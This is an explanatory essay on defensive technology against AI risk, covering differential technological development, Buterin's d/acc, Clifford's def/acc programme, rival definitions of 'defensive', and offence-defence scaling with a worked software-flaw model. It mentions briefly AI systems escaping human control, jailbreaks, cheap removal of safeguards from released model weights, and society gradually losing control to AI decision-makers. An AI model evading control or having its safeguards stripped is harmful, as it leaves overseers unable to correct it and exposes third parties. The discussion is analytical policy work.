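# Defensive technology against AI risk: what counts as defensive, and whether it can pay for itself

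## What is the case for building defensive technology against AI risk?

Defensive technology makes harm less likely or less severe and helps protectors more than attackers. In debates about AI risk, the term covers software that finds and repairs security flaws, early warning of disease outbreaks, cleaner indoor air, and tools that test AI systems before people rely on them. Supporters want companies, governments and donors to build this technology sooner than they otherwise would. They expect AI to give many people new means of attack, and some also fear that AI systems will escape human control.

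A government can restrict a method for designing dangerous viruses by forbidding the research, licensing the laboratories and making AI companies block questions about it. Or it can work on air filters, fast tests and vaccine plants, so that a virus infects few people even if somebody releases one. In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, Matt Clifford (2024), co-founder of the technology startup incubator Entrepreneurs First, called restriction "blunt the spear" and protection "strengthen the shield". His own example was nuclear war. With better missile defence, he wrote, Annie Jacobsen's book about a nuclear exchange would end happily after a few pages. He did not dismiss regulation, but he called better defensive technology "close to a free lunch", which is a strong claim.

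### Origins of the idea

The idea of promoting defense to reduce risk is much older than AI. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, suggests that the Mohists, a philosophical school in China's Warring States era, may have been the first to act on it. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states, spread knowledge of defensive warfare, and helped cities under attack. They hoped to make aggressive war impractical.

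The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave the modern version its name, differential technological development. He argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, probably nobody can prevent its development, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, and some technologies need neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfectly enforced ban may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but not for a self-replicating machine that could ruin the biosphere after a single release. People can still change how fast particular technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. So Bostrom wanted them to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that meant developing vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective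 gear and sensors early, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

Later retellings tend to omit two parts of Bostrom's original version. First, it called for slowing some technologies as well as speeding up others, whereas Clifford presents the spear and the shield as alternatives. Second, it included superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to speed up, because it could help with the other dangers. Bostrom knew that superintelligence had its own dangers, but thought people would have to face them at some point anyway.

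Sandberg's survey of past bans partly supports Bostrom's pessimism. Bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides. They tend to fail when people have strong reasons to want the technology and can develop it cheaply and out of sight. The US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s and largely failed, because code crosses borders so easily. The 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons was more successful. States agreed to it before anyone had used such a weapon in battle, and interest has stayed low since. None of the bans worked completely, and Sandberg's cases are a selection of well-known ones, so the pattern is only a rule of thumb. AI is a mixed case by these criteria, since training the largest models takes large, visible data centres, but anyone who has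 a finished model can copy the file.

If bans on dangerous technologies don't fully hold, it matters more whether defenses arrive first. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and if they had come first, the peoples of the New World would have escaped massive pandemics.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a principle for people who fund and regulate research. Their model case is climate change, where the advance of low-emission technology shows that the relative timing of technologies can reduce harm. They propose looking across a portfolio of technologies for similar opportunities to delay or halt those that raise a risk, and to bring forward others that defend against it, make the risky technology safer or replace it. This requires someone to foresee what a technology will do and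 to be able to change when it arrives. They find that both are "sometimes viable", and offer the approach as one lens among others for governing innovation.

The comparison with climate technology makes defensive technology look easier to sell than it is, though. People want the electricity from a solar panel whether or not they care about the climate, but an outbreak detector gives its buyer no visible benefit when there is no outbreak.

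### Buterin's argument

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, brought the idea to a much larger audience in November 2023 with *My techno-optimism*. Fortune (2023) described the essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin called his programme d/acc, for decentralized, democratic, differential defensive acceleration.

Buterin begins by agreeing with Andreessen that technological progress has done great good. Life expectancy rose so much over the past century, in rich and poor regions alike, that even the effect of the world wars looks small by comparison. He concludes that delaying technology by even ten years would do enormous harm. But he also argues that it matters which technologies get built, as well as how fast. Some improve the world much more reliably than others, and some repair the damage that others do. He thinks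 the world builds too much of some kinds and too little of others.

Buterin also argues that the pursuit of profit will not correct this by itself. He points out that air pollution has fallen a long way since London's Great Smog of 1952, the ozone layer is recovering, and solar panels have improved enormously. In each case, he argues, people brought the change about deliberately, through treaties, public pressure and research funding. These examples support the claim that markets alone provide too little of some kinds of protection, but they give less support to defensive technology in particular. The ozone layer, for instance, is recovering because of the Montreal Protocol, an international agreement that phases out the chemicals that damage it rather than developing a defense against them.

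The most distinctive part of Buterin's case is his political argument that people can stay free without a strong central protector where defence is easy. His example is Switzerland, which leaves much of its power to its cantons and has survived severe political pressure partly because of its mountains. He gives the open steppes of Eurasia as an example of the opposite. Technology might offer protection similar to that of mountains. Governments have less reason to invade people's privacy in pursuit of hackers when the internet is more secure, and less reason to police people who might spread a disease when vaccines arrive faster. However, a few regional examples don't establish a general link between easy defence and freedom. Somebody also has to pay for defensive technology, whereas mountains protect the people behind them for free.

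Buterin expresses distrust of central protectors throughout the essay. He ran nine small polls asking whether people would rather wait ten years for highly advanced AI or let a single company, government or international body monopolize it for that long. A majority chose the delay in all nine. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the results probably reflect the views of his audience more than those of the public.

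Buterin sorts defences into four fields: physical and biological defence in the world of atoms, and cyber and information defence in the world of bits. For physical defence, which works at large scale, he rates resilient infrastructure above missile shields. He expects broken supply chains to kill more people in a nuclear war than blast and radiation would, and he notes that satellite internet helped keep Ukraine connected during its war with Russia. Biological defence covers clean indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, cheap tests and fast vaccines. Cyber defence deals with attacks where reasonable people can easily agree on who the attacker is, such as theft from a digital wallet. Its tools include hardened operating systems and cryptography that lets a person prove one fact without revealing others. Information defence deals with cases where that is contested, such as misinformation.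 For these Buterin likes tools that pool many people's judgement, such as Community Notes, which attaches corrections to Twitter posts and favours corrections that users across the political spectrum approve.

He admits that none of this deals directly with a superintelligent AI that turns against people. For that risk, he proposed building AI as a tool that extends human thinking and, in the long run, joining human and machine minds through brain-computer interfaces, a far more speculative programme than air filters.

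Clifford applied the idea to business in May 2024. He had advised the British government on its AI Safety Institute and co-led the negotiations for the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. When he returned to Entrepreneurs First, he asked what the private sector could do. His answer was def/acc, a London programme for founders of defensive companies. The name keeps the idea of defensive acceleration but drops the emphasis on decentralization. Founders would get living expenses for twelve weeks, after which Entrepreneurs First could invest $125,000 for 8% of a company and another $125,000 that would convert into shares later. Clifford expected the work to "produce some great companies in the process", so he assumed from the start that defensive technology could also be good business.

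In *d/acc*, a review of the programme's first year, Buterin (2025) keeps decentralization alongside defence and acceleration, and defends the combination by describing what goes wrong without each part. Without the emphasis on defence, the world stays open to catastrophe, or to someone who poses as a protector and then never leaves. Without decentralization, everyone depends on a central authority that may itself be the source of the danger. His examples from Covid are the still disputed possibility that government-funded virus research started the pandemic, and the years the World Health Organization took to acknowledge that the disease is airborne. Without acceleration, people forgo the benefits of growth while anyone who cheats on a slowdown gets ahead. He grants that some slowdowns, such as nuclear non-proliferation, have worked so far, but he does not believe they can work forever.

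### The positions it answers

In an interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained the disagreement through three pictures. In the accelerationist's picture, a single road leads to a bright castle, and a bear behind the traveller kills anyone who dawdles. In the pessimist's picture, there is no bear, the bright castle is beside the traveller or already behind, and the road leads on to a dark castle. In Buterin's own picture, there is a bear, and the road forks, with a castle at the end of each branch.

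In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) treats stagnation as humanity's normal condition for most of its history, and enthusiasm for technology and markets as the way out. Humans spent their first 290,000 years as foragers, he writes, and even after they took up farming "progress was painfully slow". An online movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, holds much the same view. Buterin agrees with its followers on many points, for example that regulators took too long over Covid tests and malaria vaccines. He disagrees with them about military technology, where unqualified enthusiasm seems to him to require faith that the strongest power will always be one of the good guys.

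The picture of the pessimist is not quite fair to people in AI safety who want to slow AI down, since most of them have no quarrel with technology in general. Buterin gave a better version of their case in 2025 and called it the most compelling objection to his essay. In his paraphrase, society could build all of these defences if powerful AI were fifty years away, but AI may match human abilities in general in only three years and reach superintelligence three years later. Accelerating good technology would then be too slow, and someone would also have to slow down the bad, with laws that may upset powerful people. If anything, the environmental examples strengthen this objection. Smog and acid rain did damage for years while people worked out what to do, but a catastrophe that ended everything would leave no chance to respond afterwards.

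Buterin partly agreed. He prefers rules that make people liable for the damage their AI does. If he became convinced that stronger measures were needed, he would want industrial AI chips that stop working unless several international bodies approve them every week. In an emergency, those bodies could then cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. This brought back the idea of slowing development, which Bostrom had included and the 2023 essay had mostly left out.

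How much people want to slow AI down depends heavily on how likely they think disaster is. Buterin had put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at around 10%, and lowered it to 8 or 9% in the interview. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, called a figure in that region almost maximally inconvenient. At one in a thousand, the benefits of speed would easily outweigh the risk, and at one in two, the present course would be crazy, but near one in ten neither answer is clear. Defensive technology appeals most in this range, because people can agree to build it without first agreeing on the probability. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, credited Buterin's essay with synthesizing ideas that people often think are in tension. Wiblin thought it might be the only text that both Andreessen and a well-known account warning of extinction from AI had shared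 with approval.

### Who would pay for it?

Even if people agree that a defensive technology is worth having, there may be no one willing to pay for it. A few terms from economics and technology policy help explain why.

A technology is dual-use when it can serve both harm and protection. For example, a program that finds software flaws helps both the firm that repairs them and the thief who exploits them. This is one reason people dispute which technologies count as defensive.

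An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. For example, an employer who installs air filters also protects employees' families.

A public good is something that is hard to stop people from using and that one person's use does not diminish. When a health agency publishes an outbreak warning, everyone can act on it, including people who paid nothing towards it. Bostrom described reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster, as a global public good, and wanted an international framework to share its cost.

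Companies that build defensive technology have to compete for engineers and investors with companies that sell general-purpose AI, meaning models sold for many tasks rather than built for one protective use. The models behind ChatGPT, for example, draft letters and write code.

Buterin holds that profit will not lead developers in the right direction, yet he also says d/acc is appealing partly because it tells them to "build profitable things", only more selectively. He also wants much of biological defence to be open source and free to its users. These positions are compatible if some defences are useful enough to their buyers to support a business while others are funded another way, but then it matters a great deal which defences belong in each group. Clifford's free lunch requires that defence works, in the sense that money spent on a shield buys more safety than an attacker can cheaply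 undo, and that it can pay for itself even though so much of the benefit goes to people who are never charged.

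## What makes a technology defensive?

Clifford's image of the spear and the shield depends on people being able to tell one from the other. They can tell that an air filter is defensive, since it is hard to see how anyone would attack a city with one. A program that finds software flaws is harder to classify, and so is missile defence, which was Clifford's own example. People who write about defensive technology have defined "defensive" in at least four ways, and these definitions give different lists of defensive technologies.

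### Four ways to draw the line

*Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, the forum post that announced a paper by Sandbrink and colleagues, describes three kinds of protection against a risky technology. Safety technologies modify the risky technology, defensive technologies lower the risk without modifying it, and substitutes offer similar benefits at less risk. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renames the approach but keeps these classes.

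Sandberg, one of the co-authors, classes the coded locks introduced on nuclear weapons in the 1960s as a safety technology, seat belts and airbags as defensive, and clean energy as a substitute for fossil fuels. The locks also show what can happen when safety comes late. The military resented them, was slow to adopt them, and may have set the codes to all zeros. The line between safety and defence is hard to draw in these examples. Sandberg counts seat belts as defensive because they leave the basic car alone, yet he counts carbon capture at power plants as a safety technology, though it is also equipment added to an existing machine.

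The scheme covers accidents and slow damage as well as attacks, but who owns the protection makes no difference. A missile shield is defensive because it lowers the risk from missiles without changing the missiles, whatever its owner plans to do once protected. The scheme also, oddly, leaves out natural hazards. Strictly speaking, an air filter qualifies because laboratories can release viruses, not because it also protects against ordinary flu.

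*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts measures against AI risk by where they act in a chain of events: a developer builds an AI capability, the capability spreads to users, somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Measures that change which capabilities exist, or who gets them, are "capability-modifying". Measures that act later in the chain are adaptation, which takes the AI as given and changes the society around it. The paper compares this with climate policy, where some measures cut emissions and others prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

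The running example is a criminal who uses an AI model to write deceptive emails to a company's staff, hoping to obtain sensitive information. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier, for instance by hiding the staff's contact details or threatening punishment. Defence makes the emails less likely to succeed once they arrive, through staff training, warnings about suspicious messages and tight limits on who can open sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage if the criminal gets in, for instance by keeping some false documents on the server.

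Much of this isn't technology. For example, the authors' remedies for election manipulation include rerunning the election. They exclude changes to the AI itself from adaptation, so training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't count, however much harm it prevents. How a measure is classified also depends on which event a person treats as the initial harm, and the authors acknowledge that one case can fit the scheme in several equally valid ways. In their example of attacks on critical infrastructure, better detection of intruders is avoidance, while finding and patching flaws is defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the closely related idea of resilience, which is the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. It presents resilience as a further layer alongside technical safeguards and describes current efforts as uneven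 and largely untested.

*Beyond Defensive Technology*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, instead defines defensive technologies broadly as those that preserve a state of affairs people want to keep, and narrowly as those that counter deliberate attacks. A fire sprinkler is defensive only in the broad sense. The post divides the broad class into technologies that secure, assure and insure. Technologies that secure make sure that what people intend to happen does happen, as encryption and a rocket's heat shield do. Those that assure reduce uncertainty about the future, as prediction markets and early detection of pathogens do. Those that insure help people recover, as airbags, bunkers and actual insurance do. The three kinds support each other. For example, good forecasts help an insurer set its prices, and insurance can keep a company solvent after a failure so that it can invest in better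 security.

This definition is very wide, and its weak point is its reliance on the status quo, because protecting people sometimes requires changing it. For example, a hospital that replaces all its insecure computers changes the status quo and becomes safer. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) describes the same tension in research on resilience, between coping, which keeps a system's structure and identity, and adaptation, which can mean giving them up.

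Buterin's test is the only one of the four that compares attack with defence. In *d/acc*, he asks for tools that are by their nature better for building and protecting than for destroying. He wants them to keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". The other definitions would count a tool that finds security flaws as defensive when a defender uses it to prevent harm, but Buterin's would count it only if it helps defenders more than attackers.

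He doesn't say how to measure this. He uses "attack" to mean, roughly, doing things to others that go against their interests and that they feel a need to react to, and people disagree about what their interests are. He conceded in a 2023 passage, which Nielsen quotes, that some technologies could be both offensive and defensive.

### Nielsen's objection

In his notes on Buterin's essay, Nielsen objected that most technologies are in some sense dual-use. He saw problems with the obvious rule that a technology is offensive if a group that has it can kill people in another country, and defensive if the group can save lives with it. Many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive, and a group can kill people by withholding a vaccine, which doesn't make the vaccine a weapon. He thought it was often clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, though even that is tricky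 with something like misinformation, since people who spread it often sincerely believe they are helping others.

Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, worked through harder cases. The ability to strike back after a nuclear attack looks offensive because it can devastate a country, and defensive because it discourages attacks. Which matters more may depend on the owner's military doctrine, institutions and relations with other countries. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield seems defensive, but many analysts claimed that it would make the United States less vulnerable to retaliation and so more likely to strike first, and it might have provoked the Soviet Union to act rashly. Brain-computer interfaces, on which Buterin rests his long-term hopes, could put people on a more equal footing with AI, or they could give companies and governments a way to influence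 minds. Nielsen noticed that when he discussed such cases, people often denied any ambiguity, with some telling him that the technology was obviously defensive and others that it was obviously offensive.

Judgements about which technologies are defensive also change as people's worries change. Bostrom's 2002 list of risk-reducing technologies included superintelligence and surveillance. Nielsen suspects that few people would now describe superintelligence as risk-reducing, and he expects surveillance to increase risk by default.

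Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, take the objection further for AI. They argue that, with some exceptions, an AI system has no built-in leaning towards offence or defence. Its leaning depends on how people develop, deploy and control it, and can favour attackers in one field and protectors in another.

Sandberg concedes a good deal of this. Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no reason to keep it secret, and American engineers then drew on it for the stealth bomber. But such judgements, though often unreliable, can still work in particular cases, such as judging that solar power is roughly good or that a new long-lived poison in the environment is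 roughly bad. Sandberg expects foresight to be easier when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to watch what happens. People could tell that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than a conventional one long before anybody built it, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones.

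That means we can still call a fair number of technologies defensive, though it doesn't give us a permanent list of good inventions. Nielsen has no doubts about flame-retardant building materials or aircraft safety. Several of his hard cases depend on who holds the technology and what they intend to do with it, which a funder can ask about separately. He also recommends regular re-evaluation by independent people from diverse backgrounds, which makes sense if the answer can change when someone else gets the tool.

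### Defending the wrong thing

A technology that everybody agrees is defensive may still defend something bad. *Beyond Defensive Technology* gives the example of research that makes AI models resist jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get a model to break its rules. This is about as defensive as research gets, but a dictator could use AI models to watch what his subjects do online and remove unwelcome opinions. The better the research, the less chance his subjects would have of tricking the models. The author admits that this example may seem slightly contrived, and adds plainer ones. Forecasting tools can predict an insurrection, and encryption hides child abuse material as well as it hides dangerous biological information.

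A partial reply is that many threats, such as fires, pandemics and worn-out machines, are bad for nearly everyone, whatever their politics. The author thinks most defensive technologies do more good than harm because people agree on so much. This argument holds for air filters but is weaker for tools used against human opponents. Buterin's answer for those tools is decentralization. If the dictator's subjects have encryption and he has no master key, the technology protects them from him.

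Decentralization also has drawbacks. The same encryption protects criminals, and the LessWrong author warns that decentralized AI could become a refuge for people who want to evade limits on powerful models. But decentralization makes those already in power less likely to be the main beneficiaries. The author would still release a tool that bad actors might copy if, for example, it protected many people and the bad actors could do relatively little harm with it.

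A good defence can also embolden its owner. A country with better bunkers has less to fear from war and may start more wars, and its enemies may decide to attack. One proposal is to build defences that stop working when their owner misuses them, such as bunkers that self-destruct if the country starts an illegitimate war, but its author concedes that organizations are very unlikely to accept this kind of back door.

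A better reply is that a defense usually emboldens its owner only when others lack it. If one country alone has a vaccine, it could release the disease and stay safe. Nielsen mentions accounts of invaders who deliberately infected native populations with smallpox and relied on their own immunity. That advantage disappears once everybody has the vaccine. The reply is weaker for missile shields, because they take years to build and one side will probably finish first.

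### A short test

These definitions and objections suggest four questions to ask about a particular technology.

One test of whether a technology is defensive is who would gain more from it, an attacker or a protector, if both had similar money and skill and got it on the same day. This makes Buterin's comparison more definite and ignores the owner's stated intentions, so a nuclear weapon doesn't pass just because its owner calls it defensive. In practice, access is seldom equal. Bernardi and colleagues point out that widely available AI systems may lag behind the best ones, so protectors with early access could find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. This head start can make a tool defensive for a while even if it would help both sides equally at equal access. How long the advantage lasts depends partly on what each side invests.

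*Does the design reveal how to attack?* Nobody can learn to make a virus from the plans for an air filter, but a flaw finder's report lists ways to break into a system. Corsi and colleagues also point to adaptability, which is how easily somebody can modify an AI system or repurpose it. That depends a lot on whether outsiders can get the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work.

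*Does wide distribution help?* If people become safer as more of them have a tool, spreading it addresses the problems of the withheld vaccine and the emboldened owner. If the tool is safe only when certain people have it, somebody has to choose them and everyone else has to trust that choice, which brings back the assumption about the good guys that Buterin wanted to avoid.

Whether a technology is defensive depends partly on whom it protects from whom. The dictator's jailbreak-proof models are the extreme case, but protection can also shift danger onto others when nobody is attacking. *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post on safety technologies, gives the examples of SUVs, which shift risk onto people in smaller cars, and flood barriers, which increase erosion on neighbouring properties.

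A technology is clearly defensive if defenders gain more from it than attackers when both have equal access, its design gives attackers little help, and people are safer the further it spreads. If its design helps attackers too much or its spread makes people less safe, that may be a reason to restrict its release rather than abandon it. There is no comparable standard for whom a technology should protect. Two people can agree on every fact about encryption and still disagree about whether the police should be able to read a suspect's messages, and it is better to argue about that openly than to build one side's answer into the definition of "defensive".

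| Technology | Who gains most at equal access? | Does the design reveal how to attack? | Does wide distribution help? | Whom does it protect from whom? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Protectors | Rarely | Yes; the danger lies in withholding it | Recipients and their contacts from a disease | Defensive |
| Indoor air cleaning | Protectors | No | Yes | People in a building from airborne disease | Defensive |
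| Encryption | Anyone with a secret | No | Mostly | Individuals from thieves and governments; criminals from police | Defensive, but people dispute whom it should protect |
| Automated flaw finder | Unclear | Yes, until somebody repairs the flaw | Only if owners repair faster than attackers exploit | Software users from intruders, if owners get there first | Dual-use; defensive with a head start |
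| Missile defence | Disputed | Partly, since an interceptor is also a missile | Disputed | Its owner from rivals, who may end up more exposed | Depends on the owner's doctrine |
| Mass surveillance | Whoever runs the system | Not directly, but the records help anyone who steals them | No | The public from attackers; rulers from the public | Not defensive by default |
| Training a model to refuse harmful requests | The public, if users can't undo it | Very little | Yes, and every model without it is a gap | Other people from the model's users; under a dictator, the ruler from his subjects | Defensive in effect, but fragile |

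Indoor air cleaning is the clearest example of a defensive technology because it works on germs from any source and leaves nobody worse off. Vaccines are nearly as clear an example, though Sandberg notes an exception in proposed vaccines that would spread by themselves through animal populations. These rely on transmissible viruses and clearly pose biosecurity risks.

Encryption does better on the test than its reputation suggests. Sandberg lists it among the technologies whose value people still contest, but they mostly disagree about whom it protects. Extortionists do use it offensively, encrypting their victims' files and demanding payment. Still, people mainly use it to keep secrets, and publishing a good encryption method doesn't help anyone break it.

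Missile defence looks much less free of drawbacks than it did in Clifford's account. Perfect shields on both sides might make everybody safer, but the shields governments can build will be imperfect and arrive at different times. Whether those shields make everybody safer depends on what the better-protected side does with its advantage.

The table's classification of surveillance contradicts Bostrom's early view. He reasoned that surveillance makes it easier to enforce rules against dangerous technologies. Buterin discusses an extreme scenario in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. He rejects it because he generally distrusts central protectors. A population watched that closely couldn't do much if its protectors became the danger. Nielsen has explored whether surveillance could be provably beneficial, but he calls the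 idea speculative. A surveillance system that held its operators as accountable as everyone else would be worth reassessing.

Refusal training is fragile because it protects only when a model has it. Bernardi and colleagues observe that small teams with access to a model's weights can often remove its safeguards cheaply, and that some developers release models without any.

### Does alignment research count?

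Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue goals that are good for people, or at least not work against them. Sandbrink and colleagues would classify it as a safety technology rather than a defensive one, because it modifies the risky technology itself, but it is still among the technologies they want developed sooner. Sandberg considers it a very clear case for earlier development, because he thinks disaster is likely if powerful AI arrives before there is a way to make it safe.

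Bernardi and colleagues count work on an AI system's behaviour as defence in one case but not in another. They class refusal training and resistance to jailbreaks as capability-modifying, and so not as adaptation. But in their example of a society that gradually loses control to AI decision-makers, the defences include heavy investment in making AI systems act as people wish, even where humans can't supervise them effectively, which is alignment research. This is probably because the harmful "use" in that example is a growing reliance on AI in general, so work on the AI's behaviour can come later in the chain of events leading to harm. Even so, the same research project could qualify as defence or not, depending on how the researchers describe it in their grant application.

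Under the status-quo definition, alignment fits among the securing technologies, which make sure that what people intend actually happens. Under Buterin's test, whether alignment is defensive depends on the method. A method that makes AI obey its operator protects the operator from the AI, but it doesn't protect the people a malicious operator wants to harm, and may put them in more danger. A method that also stops the AI from harming third parties does better on this test.

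Nielsen calls successful alignment work an example of differential technological development, but he also thinks some alignment and safety work has plausibly sped up the arrival of superintelligence. And however well a developer aligns its own AI, that doesn't change its enemies' systems.

These distinctions affect where money goes. Nielsen worries about definitions because funders increasingly pay for work under this heading and could inadvertently create more problems than they solve. Bernardi and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and private entities to fund adaptation sufficiently. A fund that followed their main definition would pay for patching hospital software but not for refusal training. One that counted all alignment work as defensive could spend its whole budget on the models and leave hospital software as vulnerable as before. If that work also made the models more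 capable, the fund would add to the risk it was meant to reduce.

Climate policy partly addresses this by counting the two kinds of spending separately. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. To calculate a comparable figure for AI, someone would first have to decide which kind of spending alignment research counts as.

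## When does better technology help defenders more than attackers?

Attackers and defenders who have the same tool for finding flaws may not gain equally from it, and the side that gains more can change as the tool improves. One way to describe this is the offence-defence balance, a concept from military theory. It measures how much a defender must spend to stop an attacker who spends a given amount. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones gave the example of a state that needs $3 million of forces to defeat a neighbour with $1 million of defences. He would call that balance 3 to 1, which favours the defender.

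The balance between attack and defense depends on who is fighting, how, and over what. For example, a country that no army could invade may still be easy to hack.

### What happens when both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, pointed out that using a fixed figure like 3 to 1 means assuming the ratio holds at every level of spending. Under that assumption, $6 million is just enough to defeat $2 million, and $600 million is just enough to defeat $200 million. They asked whether the balance stays the same as both sides invest more. The question matters for AI because better software can multiply what each side gets done, much as a bigger budget would.

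To study it, they use a function F(A, D), which gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. They keep the ratio of A to D fixed, increase both, and see whether the attacker does better or worse.

The level of spending can matter, as it does with a border wall. If a country can afford to wall off only half its border, an invader can walk around the end. With twice the money, the country can close the gap, so the second half of the wall is worth far more than the first. France's Maginot Line didn't cover the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of that in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

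In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion, the defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its troops in a few places. The attacker needs about three times the defender's numbers at the point of attack, by an old rule of thumb, which is easy to arrange when both armies are small and the front is long. But soldiers who crowd together get in each other's way, so an army can usefully put only so many in one place. Once the defender is near that limit along the whole front, the attacker can no longer outnumber it by enough at any point. As both armies grow, the advantage therefore goes first to the attacker and later to the defender, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

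They use the Normandy landings to illustrate how the size of both armies can affect whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The Allies used deception to make the Germans guard many beaches, then landed in force at a few, and still had trouble with congestion on one of them. The Germans could have defended every plausible beach if both armies had been much larger. If both had been much smaller, the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything.

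The pattern should appear wherever covering a weak point well makes it safe, enough money can cover every weak point, less money leaves gaps, and an attack that fails at every point fails altogether. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets these conditions. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. On average, two out of 10 missiles get through, and 20 out of 100. To reverse this trend, the ship would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, but interceptors packed that closely would interfere with one another. Drones that can hover and coordinate might be able to form such a wall, though that is far from certain.

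### A program with 100 flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe's other main model is about software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. The numbers here are invented for illustration, but the formula is a simple case of theirs.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find a share p of them. If the defender has already repaired the flaws it found, the attacker is left with 100p(1 − p) flaws that only it knows about. At p = 0.1, the attacker finds 10 flaws and the defender has repaired 1 of them, which leaves 9. At p = 0.5, the attacker finds 50 and the defender has repaired 25 of them, which leaves 25. At p = 0.9, the attacker finds 90 and the defender has repaired 81 of them, which leaves 9 again. As both sides' tools improve, the number of flaws known only to the attacker rises until each side can find half of all the flaws, then falls.

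But a repair gives no protection until someone installs it. If 30% of repairs go uninstalled, the defender closes only a fraction 0.7p of the flaws the attacker has found, which leaves the attacker 100p(1 − 0.7p) flaws to use.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if owners install every repair | Usable flaws if 30% of repairs go uninstalled |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.3 |
| 50% | 25 | 32.5 |
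| 90% | 9 | 33.3 |
| 100% | 0 | 30 |

The later gains for defence almost disappear. The number of usable flaws peaks at about 36, when each side finds 71% of all flaws, and falls only to 30 with perfect tools. If half of all repairs went uninstalled, the number would keep rising as the tools improved. When each side finds 90% of flaws (p = 0.9), installing every repair would cut the usable flaws from 33 to 9, while perfecting both sides' tools would cut them only to 30.

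Nobody knows how large p is for real software, because nobody can count the undiscovered flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a contest for AI security tools held by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the final, one system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted. If both sides found that share, the attacker would have about 18 usable flaws with every repair installed, and about 35 with 30% of repairs uninstalled. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so the share for real software could be much lower.

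The example assumes that each side's discoveries are independent. If both sides run the same tool, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender, who can repair them. If their discoveries were identical and owners installed every repair, the attacker would have no usable flaws at any value of p. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to have found the flaws that defenders find, so repairing them does little good. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the most sophisticated analysis they knew of supported his view, though not conclusively. Their model gives a similar result at low investment, since at p = 0.1 the defender has repaired only one in ten of the attacker's flaws. But they thought highly optimized tools might find the same flaws more often than human experts do.

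The example also assumes a fixed set of 100 flaws, but programmers keep adding new ones. To win in the long run, defenders must find a large majority of the flaws, faster than new ones appear.

The number of flaws is also a poor measure of damage, because some flaws let an intruder take over a machine and others barely matter. An attacker who needs only one way in may be about as well off with 9 flaws as with 25. Even if owners installed every repair, each side would have to find about 99% of the flaws before the attacker was left with only one on average. But some attacks need several flaws at once, so repairing one of them may be enough to stop the attack. Stuxnet, the attack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, used four previously unknown flaws in Windows.

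Uninstalled repairs may be more dangerous than the formula implies, because a published repair can reveal the flaw to attackers. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that government-linked groups have used AI to analyse publicly disclosed flaws. If attackers learned of every flaw that defenders repaired, then at p = 0.9 they would have 36 usable flaws instead of 33.

The biggest assumption is that both sides make the effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that the promise of defensive scaling depends on companies investing in defence. If the defender does nothing, the attacker can use every flaw it finds, so better tools only help the attacker.

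### Why biology is different

Publishing a flaw can make software safer. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes an argument by the legal scholar Peter Swire that openness about code helps defenders more than hackers. Flaws are hard to keep secret anyway, and programmers who learn of one can change the code. By contrast, an army gains little from publishing a map of its minefields, because outsiders have little to teach it.

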